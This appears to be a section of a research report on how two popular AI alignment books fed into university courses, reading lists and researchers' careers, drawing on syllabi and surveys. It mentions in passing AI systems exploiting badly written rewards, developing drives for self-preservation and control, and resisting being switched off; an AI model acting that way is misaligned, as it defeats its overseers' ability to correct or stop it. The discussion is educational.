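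According to the publisher's page for Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), more than 1,500 universities use the textbook. That number doesn't measure how many courses include the sections on alignment. In December 2026 the fourth edition was still the latest the publisher listed. The global edition (Russell and Norvig, 2024) is also the fourth, despite its later date, but it numbers some chapters differently, with multi-agent decision-making as chapter 17 and reinforcement learning as chapter 23.

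### What alignment courses assigned

A widely copied course on alignment began in Cambridge, England, where the local discussion group left its members with large, random gaps in their knowledge. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered to write a structured curriculum. The course, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), first ran in early 2021. That summer it had 168 participants, who met in groups of about five. The organisers counted *Superintelligence* and other popular books among the ways people first came across the subject, and they meant the course to start roughly where such books end and lead to current research.

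The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* is adapted from an early syllabus. The 2022 version of the syllabus is Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the courses, later taught an alignment course that included *Unit 2*, on what alignment is. Its current course is *Technical AI Safety*. MAIA, a student alignment group at MIT, has published the outline of its own course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

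| Syllabus | The two books | Bostrom's work | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | Neither assigned; a summary of *Human Compatible* is optional | Paper on instrumental convergence required | Short summary required, 2016 paper optional |
| Ngo, 2022 | Neither among the weekly readings | Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* required | 2016 paper optional |
| BlueDot Impact, *Unit 2* | Neither | Extract from *Superintelligence* optional | Not in this unit |
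| BlueDot Impact, *Technical AI Safety* | Neither required beforehand | Not required beforehand | Not among the main topics |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | Neither named | Not named | Not among the topics |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because they rest on topic descriptions, and a teacher could still assign a chapter under one of those topics.

The optional summary in the first row is Shah's newsletter on *Human Compatible*. He wrote it for people already familiar with AI safety and reorganised the book's argument to suit them. Newcomers on this course could therefore read two condensed versions of Russell's ideas, one of them written for more advanced readers.

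Time is one likely reason for leaving the books out. Ngo asked for about two hours of preparation a week, or 14 hours over the seven weeks of reading. At 30 pages an hour, the main text of *Human Compatible* would take eight and a half of those hours, and the main text of *The Alignment Problem*, which is about 330 pages, would take 11.

Ngo didn't assign even one chapter of either book, but he did assign chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, which he expected to take 25 minutes, so time doesn't explain the omission. He used that chapter to teach instrumental convergence, the point Russell makes with the coffee machine. For a single introduction to the risk, Ngo suggested the transcript of a 2018 podcast conversation between Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling it "probably the best standalone resource". He didn't explain why he passed over Russell and Christian. Most of his other readings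 were free online articles, papers and videos, so he may have avoided books that people had to buy.

Ngo also wanted to use the second week of his course to teach the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which the two books barely covered. In one exercise, students have to explain why a system that exploits a badly written reward isn't an example of an inner alignment failure. *Human Compatible* would give them little help with this.

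Ngo's course overlapped more with Christian's book. Ngo required OpenAI's blog post on learning from human preferences, which describes the backflip experiment. He suggested that people with extensive machine-learning experience reproduce that research on a simpler task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then try to train a behaviour for which they couldn't write a reward function.

An exercise from the introductory week shows what a course can add to a book like Christian's. Christian explained to Wiblin and Harris that artificial neurons need a nonlinear response. Ngo's students had to work out why, by writing the equations for a network without one. If $x$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of two layers, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, the network computes

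$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)\,x + (W_2b_1 + b_2)$$

The right-hand side is a single linear layer, so the second layer adds nothing. Someone who has done this can explain it to others and check it in a new case. But Ngo warned that his curriculum didn't aim to teach practical programming or machine-learning skills, and he sent people who wanted those to other courses.

Russell's technical proposal, assistance games, became less prominent as the syllabus changed. The adapted early list requires a summary of assistance games alongside preference learning. By the 2022 version, the paper on assistance games had become the last optional reading in its week, while preference learning was still required. Ngo wrote that the theoretical case for using assistance games on tasks people can't evaluate relies on "implausibly accurate models" of human rationality and irrationality. His comment is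 close to Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, and suggests he moved the paper down because he doubted the approach. He did invite students who knew the paper to judge whether it solved the problem of inferring people's goals.

### One syllabus, many groups

A few people's choices about readings reached a large number of student groups, so each group that left out the books should not be counted as a separate vote against them. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was directing organisers of local groups to Ngo's curriculum. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, has supplied many of the people who work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact (2026) explains how other organisers can run independent versions of its courses and provides a sample advertisement for a college.

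In *AI Writeup Part 1*, Sophia describes an independent study at the University of Virginia, under Professor Anton Korinek, that drew mainly on the 2022 curriculum. One student's project can't show how often university courses assigned either book.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote an *AI safety syllabus* for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees. It now recommends the bibliography of the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead of its own reading list, because the centre's is more comprehensive and up to date. This directs technical students to Russell's research group, but not necessarily to *Human Compatible*.

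### Lists for people who haven't started yet

Organisers found more use for the books at an earlier stage. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* to explain what alignment researchers do and why. He wrote it for people who already understood why alignment might matter. He assumed they knew "a good introductory resource", and his examples were *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and Ngo's essays *AGI Safety from First Principles*.

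Nanda expected *Human Compatible* to have already introduced readers to the alignment problem and persuaded them to take it seriously, and he took on orienting them in the field himself. He still explained assistance games from the beginning, as one of three prominent plans for building safe AI, so readers didn't need to remember the second half of Russell's book. The document is unfinished and undated, and Nanda has labelled it "extremely out of date". It mentions colleagues at Anthropic, which places it in 2021 or later.

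Other lists sort readers by what they already know. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, puts both books among introductions that assume no prior knowledge. It tells readers not to be put off *Human Compatible* by the term "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", because Russell keeps things simple. It recommends *The Alignment Problem* to anyone with "some interest in machine learning", and describes it as written from the perspective of a machine-learning researcher. That description is a little misleading, since Christian was a writer reporting on other people's research, but the advice is reasonable. Christian covers far more machine learning than Russell does, and someone with no interest in it would find much of the book slow.

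*Superintelligence* appears further down, in a group for people who want to "get into the weeds". The writers warn that it came out before deep learning dominated AI and doesn't discuss large language models. Both points also apply in part to *Human Compatible*, but the writers don't repeat the warning there.

*Minds and Machines* is one person's reading list to accompany a series of essays and stories. Its compiler recommends *Human Compatible* for beginners, calling it "probably the clearest single entry point". The compiler also lists *The Alignment Problem*, describing it as "more historical and journalistic", but doesn't mark it for beginners. For someone who will read only three things, the compiler suggests *Human Compatible*, the 2019 paper that named inner alignment, and an essay on consciousness by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The paper fills the largest gap in *Human Compatible*.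 There is no evidence of how many people followed this advice.

### A launch campaign and free copies

Russell hadn't described students as the intended readers of *Human Compatible*, but his centre evidently hoped to reach some. When the book came out in October 2019, someone helping with the launch asked members of the effective altruism movement to order copies in the first few weeks, since early sales seemed to matter a great deal. This person also asked for honest reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, reasoning that a large number of reviews, including unfavourable ones, would improve the book's search ranking and make people studying the topic more likely to find it.

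A year later the centre promoted Christian's book as well. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes it as a history of "the field of technical AI safety" and names 16 of the centre's own researchers whose work it features. Stanford HAI's *Reboot* (2021), which announces a public discussion with Christian, instead presents the book to students there as an "engaging history of AI ethics". Someone who went to hear about biased algorithms could also have heard about alignment, as Christian intended when he put the chapters on bias first.

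Student groups made the books easy to get. EA IIITD, an effective altruism group at a technical university in Delhi, offers both titles among many other books on its *Request a Book* page. Williams Effective Altruism's *Books* page lists *The Alignment Problem* among its free books for students at Williams College in Massachusetts. In 2021, the organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals had funding to send each applicant a free book related to AI safety.

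In the last case, the same people who left popular books out of their weekly syllabus were willing to buy one for applicants. They seem to have thought of such books as preparation or background. But a free copy is poor evidence of influence, because many people never open the books they are given, and both student groups also offered plenty of titles unrelated to AI.

By the winter of 2023–24, at least one donor preferred a newer book. *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* offers to mail that book free to anyone, especially people new to AI risk. The donor was also open to funding local groups that wanted to hand it out.

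### Newer books and course requirements in 2025 and 2026

The two books are still recommended, but they have more competition. A later version of the AISafety.info list, *What are some good books about AI safety?*, begins with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The list still includes *Human Compatible*, below *Uncontrollable*. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* also puts the 2025 book first among its key books, followed by the centre's own textbook and then *Superintelligence*. The centre wrote that page for readers of Yudkowsky and Soares, so it is unsurprising that their book comes first.

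The centre's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), may matter more to future researchers. In it, Dan Hendrycks covers the basics of modern AI, the technical problems of safety, and the difficulty of getting companies and governments to cooperate. Smith (2025), a manager at the centre, reported in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that the centre had already used the book to teach more than 500 students online. The book is free to download and comes with lecture slides. Teachers who want to assign a whole book now have one designed for a course, which was not available in 2020.

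Many newcomers no longer start with a book. BlueDot Impact calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field" and has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. The quoted claim is advertising, but 10,000 is a large number for such a small field. Russell's textbook could still reach more people. As a made-up example, if 1,500 universities each taught it to 40 students a year and one course in ten covered the pages on alignment, 6,000 students would encounter his argument every year.

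BlueDot's current technical course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. It covers preference learning, interpretability, tests of dangerous behaviour, ways to control models that may be misaligned, and ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check. Applicants need to know roughly how developers train language models, what drives progress in AI, and how gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers. BlueDot also strongly recommends its own introductory course on AGI strategy. It doesn't ask applicants to have read any book, but its description of early-career applicants says they may have engaged with AI through a course, a university group or their "own deep reading".

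BlueDot Impact gives graduates of its technical course priority for the next stage, the *Technical AI Safety Project*, and other applicants must show equivalent knowledge. ARENA, a full-time London programme for aspiring alignment researchers, spent five weeks in the summer of 2026 on hands-on machine learning, with an optional week on neural networks for people who needed it.

*The Alignment Problem* would give an applicant some of the background for BlueDot's technical course, since Christian explains how networks learn and how people's choices can train them. But it has little on the type of network behind language models. BlueDot considers its free two-hour course sufficient preparation, while the main text of Christian's book takes about 11 hours.

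## Did people entering alignment research learn from these books?

Some people entering alignment research learned from these books, but nobody has measured how many did or how much they learned. The most direct evidence is a 2022 survey in which professional alignment researchers said they would probably recommend *The Alignment Problem* to a friend starting out. A few readers credit *Human Compatible* with making them take the subject seriously. There is little evidence that people commonly first learned about alignment from either book, and no good evidence that either taught people to do technical research.

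### How people first heard about alignment

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, surveyed 217 people about what had shaped their careers. Most of them worked on or were interested in longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future and include reducing risks from AI. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the foundation mostly invited people whose careers it expected to do a lot of good. Respondents described their histories, then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups.

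Rose doesn't name either book among the most important influences, but it was too early to measure much of their effect. The survey began 11 months after *Human Compatible* came out, and *The Alignment Problem* appeared while responses were still being collected. Rose thinks most of the reported effects happened between 2015 and 2018. The median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, so at least half of respondents can't have first met those ideas in a book from 2019. Open Philanthropy also published only the highest scores, so readers can't tell a book that scored badly from one that wasn't on the survey's list.

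The survey is better evidence of how much books in general can influence people. Nick Bostrom's works were among the few influences that scored highly on several measures, along with 80,000 Hours and local and university groups, so a book can evidently matter as much as an organisation. Across the 34 items, books, blog posts and other content received 20 to 30 percent of the credit, and organisations received 60 to 70 percent. On a question about each person's few largest influences, which also counted conversations with particular people, content received roughly 15 percent and those conversations 30 percent.

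People's answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation, work or group when an open-ended question asked what had helped them most, then ranked a different one above it when shown a list. For the same reason, people's claims that a particular book changed their career deserve some caution.

Several people who describe how they entered the field started with Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research 2025* (2025) was written by someone who found the field through Miles and 80,000 Hours. Another career changer, who wants to work on interpretability, watched one of Miles's videos and then discovered 80,000 Hours and effective altruism.

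Miles's audience may also have supplied half of the respondents to a survey in early 2021. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked anyone interested what was holding them back. One of the people behind the survey gave that estimate in a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, based on the timing of the answers. The share partly reflects where people saw the survey link, so it doesn't show how many newcomers started with Miles.

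Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, entered the field before *Human Compatible* came out. He found an internship at Russell's centre after finishing the *Sequences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of online essays, and had worked there for two summers by the time the book was published. He was eager to read it and thought it would be a key tool for outreach.

Esben Kran and colleagues asked people already engaged with AI safety where they had first come across the subject, what they thought of it then, and which arguments they now found convincing. In another comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the team reported 70 respondents and offered to share the results privately. Without the figures, the survey can't show whether either book was a common starting point.

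One person who gave up on an early version of Kran's questionnaire said they had "no clue" when they had first heard about AI safety, because they had learned about it gradually. Many people probably have the same difficulty. Someone who saw a headline about killer robots in 2015, watched a video in 2018 and read *Human Compatible* in 2020 could reasonably name any of the three as their introduction.

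Russell also hoped to reach people who already worked in AI, and many of them knew little about alignment years later. Vael Gates, who interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in 2022, found that only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 graduate students, researchers and engineers, most of them academics. Two thirds knew at least a little about the alignment problem, but only 37 percent could say the same of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee machine. Just 21 percent knew that idea well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.)

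The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gates and Field used different samples and questions, but awareness probably grew between them. Christian's title may have helped spread the phrase "the alignment problem", but ChatGPT also came out in those years and made the subject far better known.

Field didn't ask whether people had read either book. The low figure for instrumental convergence may understate what readers of Russell remembered, since a person can recall Russell's coffee example without knowing the technical term, and 51 percent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. But only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, so AI researchers as a whole may know even less.

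Sales, awards and good reader ratings show that the books reached the public, but not that anyone took up alignment research after reading them. According to Goodreads, *The Alignment Problem* was a number one bestseller on Audible and won a science communication award from the US National Academies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, named it among the books that most inspired him.

### Readers who changed their minds

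Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns about controlling superintelligent machines. This is some evidence that Russell could persuade an expert, although publishers print endorsements to sell books. But Pearl was already famous for his work on cause and effect, so his conversion isn't an example of someone entering alignment research.

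Endorsements can come from close colleagues, too. CHAI describes Christian, whose book Russell endorsed, as an affiliate and "longstanding" participant in Russell's own centre.

Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, also endorsed *Human Compatible*, calling it essential reading for anyone who cares about the future. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he later recalled that reading a preprint made him more aware that losing control of superhuman AI could threaten humanity. He understood the argument but hadn't absorbed what it meant for his own career. He still believed that AI research was on a good course and that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so he carried on with his work.

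ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. Over a few months in 2023 he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed an open letter calling for more caution, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio's willingness to act on Russell's argument evidently depended on when he expected advanced AI to arrive, though the argument itself does not. His is the best-documented case of a researcher reading Human Compatible, and the book did little to persuade him. It may have helped him see the implications of ChatGPT, though he doesn't say so. He was also describing his state of mind from about four years earlier, which is hard to remember accurately.

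A less prominent reader, a blogger who found *Human Compatible* through Scott Alexander's review, also says the book got them thinking about AI safety around 2020. At the time they couldn't see how existing narrow systems, such as chess and Go programs, would lead to a general thinker. They still found the book eye-opening, and more relevant after ChatGPT. Their favourite chapter was Russell's reply to people who ask "can't we just" switch the machine off. They said little about Russell's own proposals, which "felt really theoretical" to them.

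Another reader first heard about AI risk from people in a local effective altruism group. The reader wasn't convinced, felt anxious that a movement they liked took the idea seriously, and told themselves they weren't talented enough to work on it. They read *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* only after that, as a way to examine the idea.

Accounts like these leave out almost everyone who read a book and did nothing, or who started moving towards alignment research and gave up. Rose acknowledges the same weakness in Open Philanthropy's survey, which mainly covers success stories. Even accurate accounts can therefore make a book look much more influential than it was.

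Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 students are interested in AI and 200 of them are already worried about its risks. *Human Compatible* is read by 100 of the worried students and 100 of the other 800. Suppose also that the book doesn't affect anyone's career. Ten percent of the worried students and 1 percent of the rest go into alignment research, whether or not they have read it.

| | Students | Go into alignment research | Share |
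|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |
| Non-readers | 800 | 17 | 2.1% |

Readers of the book are more than two and a half times as likely to enter the field, and 39 percent of the new researchers can truthfully say they read it first, even though it influenced none of them. Surveys of working researchers can also underestimate a book's influence, because they miss anyone it persuaded who then failed to find a job in alignment.

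### Two tests with a short essay by Russell

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing what people read. Gates and Collin Burns came close to doing this for Russell in 2022. They contacted randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of them went through a set of short essays and talks on AI safety. These participants rated each piece on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

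Russell's piece was "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short essay from 2014. It tied with a post by John Schulman of OpenAI on the three ratings combined. A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, a specialist in language models. An article by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both popular among effective altruists, ranked below Russell's essay.

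The participants agreed with Russell's essay about as much as with those by Bowman, Schulman and Gates, but found it less informative than Bowman's or Gates's. Commenting on the readings as a whole, they asked for AI researchers, evidence and realism, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

The ranking should not be applied to *Human Compatible*, because the essay is five years older than the book and far too short to include the book's replies to sceptics or its full proposal. The participants' comments might also favour each book for a different reason, since Russell is the kind of AI researcher they wanted to hear from but relies on thought experiments, while Christian is not an AI researcher but describes real experiments on nearly every topic.

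Gates and Burns also didn't measure persuasion. Commenters on the results pointed out that Steinhardt's winning posts barely mention alignment, so readers could like and agree with them without accepting anything controversial. Because everyone read the pieces in a set order, an early one could have affected how people judged the later ones.

Field used the same essay by Russell in a better test of persuasion. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short passages chosen at random. One passage was Russell's, and two were warnings about technology by Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline was a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI.

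Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four. Overall, they became slightly more concerned, but Field found no significant effect from any of the readings. Like Bengio with the preprint, people could think well of Russell's argument without changing their opinions.

Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so a small or moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, and participants gave their second set of ratings straight afterwards. A book gives an author hours to deal with a reader's objections, and some people change their minds slowly.

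Field also found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was only −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample included some professional safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried, and they alone could account for part of the correlation.

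### What researchers recommended to beginners

The only survey with published ratings of both books is one Daniel Filan ran in June and July 2022. Filan hosts AXRP, a podcast of technical interviews with alignment researchers, and wanted to know whether the podcast was useful. He had other people promote the survey so that respondents wouldn't rate his podcast too generously. The call for responses, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources*, described the survey as a collaboration with the Centre for Effective Altruism and invited anyone interested in alignment to take part.

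Filan listed 24 resources, including courses, books, podcasts and research papers. People ticked those they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated how useful each had been, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). They also rated how likely they were to recommend each one to a friend entering the field who hadn't read widely, and to someone paid to do alignment research, from 0 (a 0 to 20 percent chance) to 4 (80 to 100 percent).

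Ninety-nine people rated at least some of the resources. The table shows average recommendation scores from two overlapping groups. "Professionals" were paid to do technical alignment research, and "newcomers" were trying to move into a technical alignment career. Filan published only the highest scores and those for AXRP, so some entries are upper limits.

| Resource | Professionals, to newcomers | Newcomers, to newcomers | Professionals, to other professionals |
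|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 or lower |
| Robert Miles's videos | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 or lower |
| *Human Compatible* | 2.8 or lower | 2.8 | 2.4 or lower |
| *Superintelligence* | 2.8 or lower | 2.6 or lower | 2.4 or lower |
| AXRP | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

If each range is counted as its midpoint, professionals gave themselves roughly a 74 percent chance of recommending Christian's book to a beginner and at most a 58 percent chance of recommending it to a colleague. They were more likely to recommend AXRP to a colleague than to a beginner. Researchers therefore seem to have treated *The Alignment Problem* as an entry text and not simply as a good book about their field, which fits Christian's aim of orienting his readers.

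The evidence that professionals preferred Christian to Russell is weaker. Christian's 3.2 has a standard error of 0.3, so if Russell's score was just under the 2.8 cut-off, the difference could easily be due to chance. Newcomers gave the two books the same score and rated both above *Superintelligence*, the only one of the three that Richard Ngo had used in his course.

*Superintelligence* had probably helped the respondents themselves more than the other two books had. Filan multiplied each resource's average usefulness rating by the number of people who had used it. *Superintelligence* scored 166, second only to the 80,000 Hours podcast, while the other two books each scored 85 or less. Its average rating was 2.6, which implies that about 64 people had used it. It had also been out for eight years, while *Human Compatible* had been out for less than three and *The Alignment Problem* for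 less than two.

Respondents overall gave each book an average usefulness rating of 2.5 or lower, below the midpoint between "moderately" and "very" useful. Professionals' average ratings were also 2.5 or lower, even though they recommended Christian's book to beginners. They may have already known the material when they read it, as Rohin Shah did.

The sample was small and came largely through effective altruism. Only 30 people said they were paid for technical alignment research, and fewer would have rated any one book. Someone who learned about assistance games from Russell's textbook and never met an effective altruist would probably not have seen the survey. Half an hour is also a low threshold for a whole book, although it excludes people who gave up after a few pages.

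Many people who study the field also know its authors. CHAI lists Filan, Gates and Turner among the researchers whose work Christian features. This didn't necessarily bias the ratings, since Filan kept his role in the survey quiet. But it means much of the evidence comes from people close to Russell's centre, who may know little about readers elsewhere.

Filan later warned against drawing firm conclusions, partly because of who takes such surveys. He also came to prefer asking whether people had learned something from a resource. Nobody appears to have asked a large group of readers that question about either book.

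In AI Safety Support's survey, done shortly after both books were out, academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas than people in industry were. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* bases this on two questions, one about what information people were missing (27 academics and 38 people in industry) and one about what would help them (31 and 89). Neither question was about particular books.

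Academics still wanted an overview a few months after *The Alignment Problem* came out, but this doesn't show that the book failed as one. Some of the academics may never have heard of it, and others may have wanted more technical detail or a research problem small enough to start on. The commenter who put the share from Miles's audience at between 20 and 70 percent also recalled that many applicants wanted help that already existed without their knowing it.

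Individual readers support the idea that Christian's book helps people get oriented in the field. Tufte (2026), who finished it in March 2026, calls it one of the more beginner-friendly ways into alignment and notes that most work in the field is in papers, blog posts and academic arguments that require much prior knowledge. Tufte most valued how Christian built this material into something cumulative, though he found Christian "occasionally too deferential" to his sources.

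Some people may have learned from Christian without reading his book. The team at 80,000 Hours read it, called it an "insightful and comprehensive review" of the research, and invited him onto their podcast, where Wiblin and Harris interviewed him for nearly three hours about the book, later research and careers. The podcast had the highest total usefulness of any resource in Filan's survey, but people rated it as a whole, and Christian's interview was only one of many episodes.

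### Learning to do the research

The clearest claim that either book taught someone technical material comes from a reviewer who already worked in machine learning. In the review *"The Alignment Problem" by Brian Christian*, they say the book taught them "lots of cool things" about the latest methods and that much of it mirrored their own technical work. They recommend it to aspiring engineers who want to catch up with machine learning, though they thought it might be out of date in a decade or two. Like Peter McCluskey, the reviewer wasn't a beginner, so their experience is weak evidence of what aspiring engineers would learn from the book.

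None of these surveys tested what readers could do, but in Filan's ratings, newcomers found two practical programs most useful. The AI Safety Camp, where people work on research projects in teams, and the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, an intensive programming course, each averaged 3.5. AGI Safety Fundamentals came next with 3.2. Neither book was among the highest scorers, so newcomers rated each at 2.7 at most.

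The comparison isn't entirely fair to the books. A bootcamp selects its students and takes weeks of their time, and those who finish may value it partly because of the effort. Few people had completed one, and only two newcomers said whether they would recommend the bootcamp. A book requires far less of people and is available to anyone, including those who don't yet know whether they want to do research.

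Many people still planned to study further after taking AGI Safety Fundamentals. When its organisers asked 61 of them about their next steps, most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many also mentioned reading more, or applying for, starting or finishing a PhD or other degree.
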